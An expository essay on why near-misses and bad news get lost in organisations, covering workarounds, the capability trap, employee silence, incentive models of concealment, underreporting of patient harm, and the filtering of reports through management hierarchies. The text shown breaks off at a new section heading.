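A monthly report to head office can show that a project met its milestone, stayed on budget and had no injuries, whether the work went to plan or staff had to work around problems. Suppose the supplier sends the wrong sensors in week four, and an engineer borrows a set from another site. In week eight, a test opens the wrong line and chlorine starts to escape, but an operator closes a hand valve in time. In week eleven, the only person who understands the old software puts off her holiday and works two weekends without logging the hours. The report would be the same if none of this had happened.

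If each of the three rescues in the second version of the project had a four-in-five chance of working, the chance that all three would work and the project would succeed was about 51%. The first version may have been nearly certain to succeed, but the director receives the same report for both.

He now has to plan the second plant. Twelve weeks seems to have been comfortable, so he allows ten. The designers want to save money by leaving out the hand valve, and he agrees because he has no record that anyone needed it. Both decisions may be reasonable if the first project went to plan. But if it needed the three rescues, he has removed the barrier that stopped the chlorine and shortened a schedule that was already too tight, leaving the second team less time for its own rescues.

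A director who knew about the rescues might still be tempted to cut the schedule. Woods describes a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement, such as new technology, to demand more or faster work. This uses up the spare capacity they would have needed to handle the next surprise.

### The capability trap

Pressure of this kind can also make an organisation worse at its work while making it look better for a time. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT explain how in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), which draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including oil, chemicals and cars. In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on capability, the amount of usable work each hour produces. Maintenance, training and removing the causes of faults build capability up slowly, and it wears away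 without them.

When output falls short of its target, managers press people to work harder. People skip breaks and work overtime, and when they can't work any more hours, they take time from maintenance and improvement. Output rises immediately because machines take time to deteriorate without maintenance. Later, capability falls, breakdowns multiply and output drops below target again. Managers respond with more pressure, and emergency repairs use up time that might have gone into preventing more breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

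Suppose a worker spends 36 hours a week producing ten units an hour and four hours on upkeep, so she makes 360 units a week. If she drops the upkeep, she makes 400 in the first week. If each week without upkeep then lowers her hourly output by 2%, her weekly output stays above 360 for six weeks and falls below it in the seventh. A manager who reviews results monthly would see a success at the first review.

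The manager would also draw the wrong lesson about his staff. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each person. Workers find two by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and overestimates the effect of his toughness on their effort by a factor of three. When output later falls, he concludes that people have slacked off again.

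Promoting people for rescuing troubled projects perpetuates the trap, because it gradually fills senior posts with people who regard a last-minute rescue as good management and may be slow to see it as a warning. One project leader interviewed by Repenning and Sterman said he had built his career on delivering troubled projects under duress.

At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, cost-cutting in the 1980s led to more breakdowns, higher maintenance costs and less planned maintenance, and by the early 1990s the refinery was well behind others in the US. In 1994, an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced a game, first developed at the chemical company Du Pont, in which players run a plant and see the results of years of maintenance decisions in a few hours. Teams of employees then began fixing the causes of breakdowns. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six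 months, but the managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. For eight years, its members had known about the problem and how to solve it, but they had believed that there was no time or money for improvements and that such problems were beyond their control.

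BP announced in 1996 that it would close the Lima refinery, which drove some people away and made others more determined, so the programme's effect there is hard to isolate. Du Pont provides a better comparison. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not, though the plants that adopted it may have been better run to begin with.

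The trap also affects what managers hear. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, interviewed 56 people at a division of a US carmaker that had introduced a new product development process. Engineers had to document their designs for others to reuse, in addition to their existing work and with no extra time before their deadlines. Those on the pilot projects abandoned much of the new process to meet their launch dates. Senior managers blamed a lack of discipline, while the engineers said they had never had the time. The general manager rated the programme a 50% success, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially affected their work.

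At one of the firms in the 2001 paper, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Each overstated his progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else's defects would be discovered first and give him time to catch up. When managers did discover shortcuts, they took them as proof that workers could not be trusted and monitored them more closely, which gave the workers more to hide.

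### When adaptation keeps people safe

Researchers in resilience engineering, Woods and Hollnagel's field, object to treating workarounds as defects. *Minding the Gaps* (2008) defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust how it functions so that it can keep operating through disturbances and continuous stress. Fairbanks, Wears and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care*, give the example of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, where operators took batteries from vehicles around the site to power the control-room instruments. Less dramatic improvisation is common. *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments* reports that junior doctors regularly improvise when several acutely ill patients arrive at once, and that this helps keep the service running. If these researchers are right, stopping people from adapting would make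 the work more dangerous, and the problem to fix is that nobody higher up can see them adapting.

This is convincing in the pharmacist's case. Shutting the door would not have made any child safer, but a manager who knew why it was open might have found him some help.

Other workarounds can do harm even when managers know about them. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns that staff sometimes bypass a barrier that is there for a good reason, or hide scarce equipment such as infusion pumps to make sure they have it for their next patient. Even if a manager knew where the hidden pumps were, a patient on another ward would still be without one. Even harmless workarounds take time that people could spend removing the cause, as the nurses' 33 minutes a shift did.

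Tucker and Edmondson recommended that workers keep making quick fixes but also report the problems. Their ideal employee is a "noisy complainer", who gets the patient clean linen and then tells both the manager and the supply department that it ran out. They also observed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were on the ward. But a nurse who complains about every shortage may seem unable to cope, and so a worse nurse than a colleague who fetches the linen without saying anything.

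## Why people who see a problem do not report it

Most employees keep quiet about a problem at some point, as a nurse might about a shortage to avoid looking like a complainer. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern they thought important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not comfortable at all.

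People keep quiet because they dislike giving bad news, fear the consequences, expect nothing to change, or doubt that the matter is serious or theirs to raise. All of these reasons except doubt about seriousness came up clearly in the interviews. Of the 40 people interviewed, 20% did not want to upset or harm someone else. Thirty percent feared being seen as troublemakers or tattletales, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 22.5% feared losing a job or a promotion. A quarter thought speaking up was pointless, and 32.5% mentioned their inexperience or junior rank. Most gave more than one reason, so a single measure is unlikely to be enough. For example, a promise not to punish anyone will have little effect on an engineer who believes that nobody reads the reports.

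The percentages are only a rough guide, because the interviewees were part-time MBA students, mostly young, who were recalling past events. Some had kept quiet about pay or harassment, which have little to do with hazards. But 35% had held back about problems with how their organisation worked or performed, which are closer to near-misses. One man at a non-profit organisation said that when there were holes in the research process, "we generally don't say anything to the directors".

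### Reluctance to give bad news

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described what they called the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to rule out explanations such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Participants took a telephone message asking a stranger, who was due to arrive, to call home about some news. They were more willing to tell the stranger that the news was good than that it was bad, although they had not caused it and had no reason to expect blame.

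People can also be reluctant to pass on bad news to someone they will never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, finders sent back more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important. If people behave the same way at work, they may be especially reluctant to pass on important warnings.

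People who hold back bad news may be protecting themselves from embarrassment or the recipient from distress. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found that participants were more reluctant to give bad news than good, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text message or by email. The pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. An organisation might therefore make reporting easier by directing reports to a department instead of to the manager whose project is in trouble, though the experiment did not test this.

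People seem more reluctant to pass on bad news to a superior. Milliken and colleagues cite studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down bad news to their superiors. Those who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor appeared to do this most, but the evidence is inconsistent. It is also hard to say how much of the silence at work comes from simple reluctance, because an engineer who finds a cracked part usually has a duty to report it, whereas someone who finds a stranger's postcard has no duty to post it.

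### Fear of punishment

The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried more about their reputation and relationships than about losing their jobs. They expected the harm from a bad reputation to grow. Colleagues would stop trusting a "troublemaker" and leave her out of discussions. She would then struggle to get their help, and her work and prospects would suffer. One woman in financial services said that it was very difficult to get any work done with such a label, and that many people who acquired one left.

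Formal protection against dismissal does not cover most of what people fear will happen if they report a problem. It helps where they expect outright retaliation, as some US air traffic staff have, but no rule can stop colleagues from excluding someone socially, for example by no longer inviting them to lunch.

An employer who never punishes anyone can still give employees a reason to stay silent. In *Is no news bad news?*, the economists Levitt and Snyder (1997) modelled an employee who learns, before a project ends, how likely it is to succeed. The employer cannot observe what the employee has learned or how hard the employee has worked. The employee makes a report, which may be false, and the employer then decides whether to cancel the project.

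Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer will receive a $10,000 bonus if her project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Halfway through, she finds a flaw that reduces the chance of success to 20%. If she keeps quiet, her expected bonus is $2,000. If she reports the flaw, her employer will cancel the project and she will get nothing. The company would gain $1 million from success and lose $500,000 from failure, so continuing will cost it $200,000 on average. It would do far better to pay her slightly more than $2,000 for reporting the flaw. Levitt and Snyder derived this pattern, in which an early warning should earn less than success but more than a failure that nobody announced.

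The payment also weakens the incentive to work hard, because an engineer whose project is hopeless can collect it too. He would expect nothing from keeping quiet, but he can claim that the project has a 20% chance of success and receive $2,000. Suppose a healthy project has a 90% chance of success, and hard work raises the chance of having one from 40% to 70% while lowering the chance of having a hopeless one from 40% to 10%. The remaining 20% of projects have the flaw either way. Hard work then adds $2,700 to an engineer's expected pay if the company doesn't pay for admissions, but only $2,100 if it does. To restore the original incentive, the company would have to raise the bonus to about $12,900 and the payment for an admission to about $2,600.

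Levitt and Snyder argue that this cost arises because the employer cancels the project. Nobody can then find out how the project would have ended, so the employer can't use the result as evidence of how hard the employee worked. If the employer could use the warning without affecting the outcome, for instance by making an investment that pays off if the project fails, it could get an honest warning at no extra cost. It would pay the employee according to the final result, and the employee would have no reason to lie. A flat salary also removes the reason to lie, but it gives the employee no financial reason to work hard.

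Employers can therefore do better by committing in advance to let some loss-making projects continue. In the example, a project with a 33% chance of success would lose $5,000 on average. The company would have to pay $3,300 to hear about it, and would then have to pay the same to everyone with a worse project. Levitt and Snyder found that if employees do not believe such a commitment, the employer may be better off not seeking early warnings.

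It is even harder to get people to report near-misses. An engineer who has seen a load slip may think there is a 99% chance that the job will finish without an accident. By the same arithmetic, keeping quiet is worth $9,900 to her, so the employer would have to make sure she lost almost nothing by reporting the slip. This is one argument for giving legal immunity to people who report, as some aviation schemes do. But the model leaves out other motives, and someone who has to stand under the next load has a strong reason to speak up even without being paid.

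A good reputation can be another reason to hide bad news. *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (Sun, 2019) models a person whose tenure depends on what an evaluator thinks of their ability. The person hides bad news, despite some disadvantage to themselves, if doing so will keep them in the job significantly longer. When a single piece of bad news would be conclusive about their ability, they always hide it while their reputation is high, but may stop once it has fallen far enough. In that case, an evaluator would be wrong to be reassured by hearing nothing bad about the people he trusts most.

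### Better-led wards with more recorded errors

Fear also distorts comparisons between teams. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher.

Edmondson suspected that nurses in these units were more willing to report and discuss their mistakes. She sent in a research assistant who did not know the error rates or which units had scored well for leadership. He found that staff in some units talked openly about errors, while those in others expected blame, and the units he judged more open tended to have higher recorded rates. His independent judgement makes the result persuasive, but the study covered only eight units. It also could not show how many errors each unit had really made, so some of the difference in recorded rates may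 have reflected a real difference in errors.

Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. In 1999 she reported that members of psychologically safer teams at a manufacturing company were more likely to discuss errors and ask for feedback. A 2017 meta-analysis of 136 samples by Lance Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and more learning.

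Most of this research relies on surveys, many of which measured all their variables at the same time, so it is unclear whether people speak up because they feel safe or feel safe because they have spoken up before without coming to harm. The evidence that psychological safety and openness are linked is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a programme to increase psychological safety will prevent accidents. The 1996 study is of more immediate use to hospital directors, because a director who rewards the unit with the fewest recorded errors may be rewarding the one where nurses are most afraid to report them.

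### Belief that nothing will change

Some people would feel safe reporting a problem but think it would be pointless. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken included both this belief and fear in their theory of organisational silence, published in 2000. They argued that silence begins partly with managers, who dislike negative feedback and may assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Employees compare experiences, watch what happens to others, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or futile. They can form this belief over one issue and then apply it to unrelated ones. Morrison and Milliken expected these beliefs to develop more often in centralised organisations and in those where managers differ demographically from the staff below them.

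The interviews with the 40 employees, held three years later, offer some support. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A man at an electronics firm said that all his colleagues were frustrated with a faulty part of a system, but that nobody in Texas was responding. A woman in financial services kept quiet because she knew the boss had responded dismissively to someone else who raised the same matter.

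Ignored reports do more harm than they appear to. A manager who receives 20 reports and answers none discourages the 20 people who sent them, and any colleagues who ask them what happened, from reporting problems in future.

Morrison later studied silence with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, using a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in a wide range of industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they found that feeling powerless plays a key part in employees' silence. People who feel powerless may expect both to be ignored and to suffer for speaking, so the finding does not distinguish futility from fear as reasons for silence. It suggests that telling people their reports are welcome will achieve little if they have no influence over anything else.

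### Doubt that it is serious, or one's own to raise

An employee can also keep quiet without being afraid or having given up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Interviews at a large corporation showed that such beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company, and surveys then tested how far the beliefs applied elsewhere. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their observation that people sometimes experience this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

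*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the paper, lists five of these beliefs:

- The boss identifies with the present way of doing things and will take a suggestion as criticism.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking up.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for one's career.

Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for other factors. Most of them are ordinary good manners, which may be why they persist. Staff can be unwilling to contradict a boss in a meeting even if he has never punished anybody.

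The demand for solid data is especially unsuitable for near-misses, because the person who notices one usually has a single event, an incomplete account of its cause and no injury. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had years of evidence of O-ring damage and still could not supply the numbers that managers wanted. A technician who has seen a valve stick once has much less evidence, and may wait for it to stick again before mentioning it.

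People think of reporting an event only if they see it as a problem. The nurse who put back the wrong bag of fluid did not think this counted as a near-miss. When several people witness the same event, each may assume that someone else will report it.

### How much goes unreported

To measure how often problems go unreported, investigators need a record of what happened that does not depend on anyone having reported it. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) created one by identifying harm to a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. It then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded. HHS OIG published the results of the first comparison in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

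All 189 hospitals had an incident reporting system, but their staff reported only 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. They reported two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported deaths included four from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

The investigators asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported some events. Administrators thought that for 62% of all events, staff had probably not realised that they should report anything, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that in these cases people had been short of time or had thought a colleague would do it. Training appeared to affect what staff recognised. They had reported every fall, a common subject of safety campaigns,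 but only one of 17 events involving catheters.

These figures are weak evidence that doubt about seriousness is the main cause of silence, because they come from administrators guessing at their staff's motives. A nurse who feared blame would be unlikely to tell an administrator so, and might well say that she hadn't thought the event reportable. The figures also cover only events that harmed patients. Near-misses are often not in the patient's record, so investigators cannot check for them in the same way, and hospitals may well miss an even larger share of them.

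The latest comparison, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, came out in July 2025 and covers patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% of the 266 events for which they supplied information, and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. They were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

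This is a large improvement on 2012, but the two studies measured different things. The later one counted an event as captured if any of a hospital's surveillance systems had picked it up. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from methods that work even when staff do not report an event.

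Disagreement over what counts as harm was the most common explanation for not reporting. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. Staff who thought reporting was futile also had some grounds for thinking so, because of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

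Unclear definitions don't explain all underreporting. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital, according to the title of a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025). Such falls are hard to mistake for trivial events. Nursing homes make these reports about themselves to the government, so the institution as well as its staff may have something to lose by reporting.

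Employers' records of worker injuries have similar gaps. In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large US construction site with medical claims from the same firms. The logs listed about three injuries per 100 workers a year, and the claims revealed nearly 11 more per 100 that should have been logged. The researchers had also surveyed workers about how seriously each firm took safety. Firms with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at firms with a good one. A client comparing contractors by their logs could therefore have mistaken one of the least safe for the safest.

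## What is lost as a report passes up through management

Once someone has reported a near-miss, managers have to condense the report and pass it on. The warning can disappear at this stage even if nobody is afraid or has given up. The laboratory director in the earlier illustration receives ten pages a month that his managers have condensed from 10,000. He cannot recover what they left out by reading the ten pages more carefully.

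According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory (the mathematics of communication), nothing done to a report can increase the information it contains about the original event. A manager who shortens it, rewords it or merges it with others can at best preserve that information.

Suppose a valve jams for one of eight equally likely reasons, four mechanical and four electrical. An engineer takes it apart and reports that the cause was one of two mechanical faults. Her manager summarises this as "a mechanical fault", which leaves four possibilities. Someone who reads only the summary cannot narrow them down any further.

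Information theorists count in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The engineer's report cut eight possibilities to two, so it contained two bits about the cause. The summary cut eight to four, so it contains one. In symbols, call the event X, the report Y and the summary Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the event affects the summary only through the report, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, then

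I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A summary need not lose anything important if it keeps everything in the report that bears on the event. But if each level of management knows only what the level below has written, the top cannot receive more information about the event than the poorest summary along the way retained. Managers with their own sources can add information. If the report is about a jammed valve, for example, a manager may have seen the same valve jam at another plant, or she can go and look at it. Qualifications are easily lost in summaries, as with the briefing slides on the damage to the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

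### Three levels and 1,000 anomalies

Managers also decide which reports to pass on. In an invented example, a company's front-line staff report 1,000 anomalies a year, ten of them serious. Each of three levels of management passes on 80% of the serious reports it receives and 20% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Serious reports | Harmless reports | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 10 | 990 | 1% |
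| After the first level | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| After the second level | 6.4 | 39.6 | 14% |
| After the third level | 5.1 | 7.9 | 39% |

Half of the serious reports never reach the chief executive, even though none of his managers is especially careless and each passes on four out of five of the serious reports they receive. The system seems to work well because he receives only about 13 reports, which he can read in a morning, and roughly two in five turn out to be serious. Nothing in them shows him that other serious reports were lost.

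The shorter list is more useful to a busy person than the original 1,000 reports, which does not contradict the theorem. The managers used details in the reports to discard most of the harmless ones. In doing so, they lost some information about the year's anomalies and could not add any that the reports lacked.

Now suppose the company adds a second channel, such as a safety department with three levels of its own, which receives the same 1,000 reports and judges them equally well. Each channel loses a serious report 48.8% of the time, so both lose it about 24% of the time. About 7.6 of the ten serious reports now reach the chief executive, along with about 16 harmless ones, which makes about 23 reports to read instead of 13.

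This calculation assumes independence, meaning that one manager's misjudgement of a report does not make the others more likely to misjudge it. But managers often share training and beliefs. At NASA, reviewers at more than one level relied on the same calculation of how much O-ring erosion was acceptable.

Suppose instead that all the managers share one blind spot, so they misjudge the same two serious reports and the same 198 harmless ones. The first level then does all the filtering, and the other two levels forward everything they receive. Eight serious reports reach the top, more than before, but they are mixed in with 198 harmless ones. The remaining two serious reports never arrive, and adding more channels with the same blind spot would not change that. A company that wants a second channel therefore needs to staff it with people who are likely to make different mistakes.

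### Losses that build up even when everyone agrees

In a 1966 lecture, the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Oliver Williamson turned the idea into a model the following year, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length.

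Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or an argument along a chain. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and some opinions were reversed. In one chain, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details. Written reports should fare better than spoken stories because a manager can forward the original, but a manager who summarises it instead may be just as satisfied with a summary that omits the warning.

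In Williamson's model, a subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intends. If α is the same at every step, an organisation with n levels carries out α to the power n − 1 of what the top intends. With five levels and an α of 90%, that is about 66%. The lost third includes instructions that people misunderstood on the way down and information that dropped out on the way up. Williamson assumed that losses compound and nothing systematically makes up for them. He predicted that beyond some size, a firm would lose more from poor control than it gained by growing, even if everyone shared the same goals, and that this would happen faster if they did not.

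Removing a level does not necessarily reduce the loss. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and each manager supervises ten people. The firm needs three levels, counting the workers, and if 90% of the information is kept at each step up, 81% reaches the top. If each manager supervises only five people, the firm needs four levels and 73% reaches the top. But a manager with five subordinates has more time to listen to each of them, and if that raises the share kept at each step to 95%, the taller firm keeps 86%.

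Marris and Mueller (1980) disputed the limit on firm size with a model in which errors grow only in proportion to the number of levels and firms can expand indefinitely. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model because it would require a copy to match the original better than the original matches itself. They also go further than Williamson, arguing from a computer simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because its leaders no longer have the information to work out what is wrong. This seems too strong as a prediction about real firms, whose leaders can visit the shop floor or ask someone outside the chain of command.

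### Officials with interests of their own

Anthony Downs, an economist who advised the RAND Corporation, put more weight on motives. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), which summarises the theory he later published in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he assumed that officials act in their own interest at least some of the time. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, while "conservers" want security and convenience and so dislike change. Others are loyal to a policy ("zealots"), an organisation or the nation. A climber might leave out a near-miss that makes him look bad, and a conserver might leave out one that would mean changing a procedure. A zealot for a new safety device might exaggerate a near-miss that the device could have prevented.

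Downs predicted that under many common conditions, these distortions would accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. People at the top of a tall hierarchy could end up with a view that was too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He also expected organisations to give too little weight to uncertainty when choosing policies, particularly when short of time.

Small biases matter more when they compound across levels of management. If reluctance to pass on bad news means that each level forwards 60% of serious reports instead of 80%, about two reach the chief executive instead of about five.

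His remedy was duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels. He admitted that these looked inefficient, but thought leaders needed them to find out how much the official channels distorted information. The second channel in the example serves the same purpose, because if a serious report arrives by only one route, the chief executive can tell that the other has lost something.

### Reviewers in series and in parallel

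Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how the arrangement of reviewers affects their mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they compared a hierarchy, where a project must get past every reviewer in turn, with a "polyarchy", where approval from any one of them is enough. Reviewers in their model are honest and have no self-interest, but they sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees, in which a set number of members must agree.

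A serious report corresponds to a good project because both deserve to get through. Three independent reviewers, each as good as the managers in the example, would produce very different results depending on the rule for letting a report through.

| Who must pass the report | Serious reports that get through, out of 10 | Harmless reports that get through, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers | 5.1 | 7.9 |
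| Any two of the three | 9.0 | 103 |
| Any one of the three | 9.9 | 483 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a missed warning does and how much it costs to investigate a false one. A veto at every level may be sensible for spending proposals, since a firm can usually survive turning down a good idea. But if the firm sends safety warnings through the same chain, each level can veto those too.

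Sah and Stiglitz also expected middle managers to forward more cases when they have more superiors, because a manager can risk forwarding a doubtful case if he knows that others will check his judgement.

### Passing up only what people cannot solve

Luis Garicano's model in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) suggests that levels of management are useful. It assumes that learning is costly and that it is hard to know in advance who can solve a given problem. Under these assumptions, the best arrangement is for workers to learn to handle common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. The model therefore predicts management by exception, which most organisations practise. In a hospital, for example, staff deal with missing linen without involving the chief surgeon.

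A worker in this model passes on a problem only if she cannot solve it. Her superiors would therefore not hear about a near-miss that someone had already dealt with, such as the chlorine leak at the invented water plant.

The four models therefore suggest different remedies. Williamson's suggests that reports should pass through fewer or more reliable steps, Downs's that there should be channels outside the control of people with something to hide, and Sah and Stiglitz's that no single manager should be able to stop a warning. Garicano's suggests that an organisation should list events that people must report even if they have already dealt with them.

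### How much people pass on in experiments

Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly ran some of the earliest experiments to measure filtering. Participants played managers in a personnel department and decided what information to send to a superior. Independent judges had already marked which items were important. In *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, Barndt (1981) reports that participants passed on about 73% of all the information and 72% of the important information. On average, then, they were no more likely to pass on important information than unimportant information.

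Barndt also describes two experiments from a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, in which participants played staff on research projects. They passed on 63% of the important items in one experiment and 77% in the other. Judging by his figures, they also passed on about a third of the unimportant items. At roughly these rates, 70% and 33%, the chief executive in the example would receive between three and four serious reports and 36 harmless ones, so the original assumptions somewhat overstated how well managers filter reports.

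But these were single-step role-plays, and judges in the Air Force experiments must have marked around 70% of the items as important. Finding ten serious anomalies among 1,000 is harder, though people may take more care if lives depend on it.

Surveys have looked for the reasons people distort what they tell their superiors. John Athanassiades (1973) found that in two occupational groups, people who were more ambitious or more insecure did so more, while those with more freedom in their work did so less. Milliken and colleagues take his work as evidence that people distort information to protect themselves. Later studies gave less support to the idea that ambition matters, and a doctoral thesis, *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, found no conclusive link between distortion and any of the four possible causes it examined.

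The evidence on trust is more consistent. In all four studies that Barndt cites, people who trusted their superior communicated more openly or accurately. The causation could run either way, since a superior who reacts well to bad news also earns trust. O'Reilly found that even people who trusted their superior were biased against passing on unfavourable information. Barndt also cites Herbert Simon's observation that subordinates are likely to tell a superior what he or she would find out anyway. If so, a second reporting channel might lead people to report more honestly through the first, as well as catching what the first misses.

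Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts that middle managers will pass on more ideas when the hierarchy around them is steeper. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) tested this prediction directly in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, using about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes at a large consumer goods company. They found cases in which middle managers in steeper hierarchies passed on fewer ideas.

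In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, participants passed on far fewer ideas when they believed they had little control over the final result. Fear of criticism for passing on a bad idea made little difference. A manager who expects his boss to drop most of what he sends may see little point in sending it, so filtering at one level can encourage more filtering below. This resembles the sense of futility that keeps front-line staff from reporting. However, fear may well matter more for near-misses, because reporting one, unlike passing on a new product idea, can mean admitting that something went wrong.

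### Status reports with errors in both directions

*The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace, reports a survey of software project managers about their routine status reports. The managers deliberately biased their reports 60% of the time, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40% of all reports were too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic.

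Executives cannot correct a mixture of exaggerated, overly gloomy and candid reports unless they know which is which. If every project manager instead added ten points to a score out of 100, executives could subtract ten and lose no information. Managers also make honest mistakes about how their projects are going. Snow, Keil and Wallace combined bias and honest mistakes in a model and estimated that only about 10% to 15% of the biased reports were accurate, and that these were accurate only because a pessimistic bias happened to cancel out a manager's mistaken optimism.

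The last figure depends on the model. The survey relied on managers to describe their own bias, which they might have understated because most people are reluctant to admit misleading their employers. The "liars' club" meetings that Repenning and Sterman describe suggest that the problem can begin below the project manager.

### Safety as managers and workers see it

If filtering makes reports more favourable as they rise, senior managers are likely to think their organisation is safer than front-line staff do. Sara Singer and colleagues surveyed staff at US hospitals in the 2000s and found that senior managers rated their hospital's commitment to safety more highly than front-line workers did.

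When executives and nurses disagree about safety, either group may be wrong. Executives see the whole hospital, while nurses may generalise from one badly run ward, but managers are responsible for safety and may judge their own work kindly. In 2009, Singer and colleagues compared survey answers at about 90 hospitals with safety problems identified from patients' discharge records. Hospitals had fewer problems where front-line staff had a better opinion of safety, but senior managers' opinions did not predict the number of problems. The comparison cannot establish cause, but it suggests that boards should ask nurses how safe their hospital is.

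In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported a similar disconnect at Boeing between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after two crashes of the 737 MAX. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, surveyed employees and held over 250 interviews. It also found that some employees were unsure which of the company's reporting systems to use and when. The panel examined Boeing's culture and procedures but did not trace particular warnings, so its findings fit the idea that filtering misled executives but do not prove it.

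Leaders may not notice filtering that researchers can detect. Tourish's *Critical upward feedback in organisations* describes a survey of 146 staff at a healthcare organisation, followed by interviews and focus groups. Staff rarely gave senior managers informal feedback, and the feedback they did give was inaccurately positive. The managers overestimated how much they received, discouraged criticism, and would not consider that the feedback might be distorted. The study covered only one organisation and the feedback was not specifically about safety, but it shows why asking executives whether they hear bad news is a poor way to find out.

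### The case for filtering

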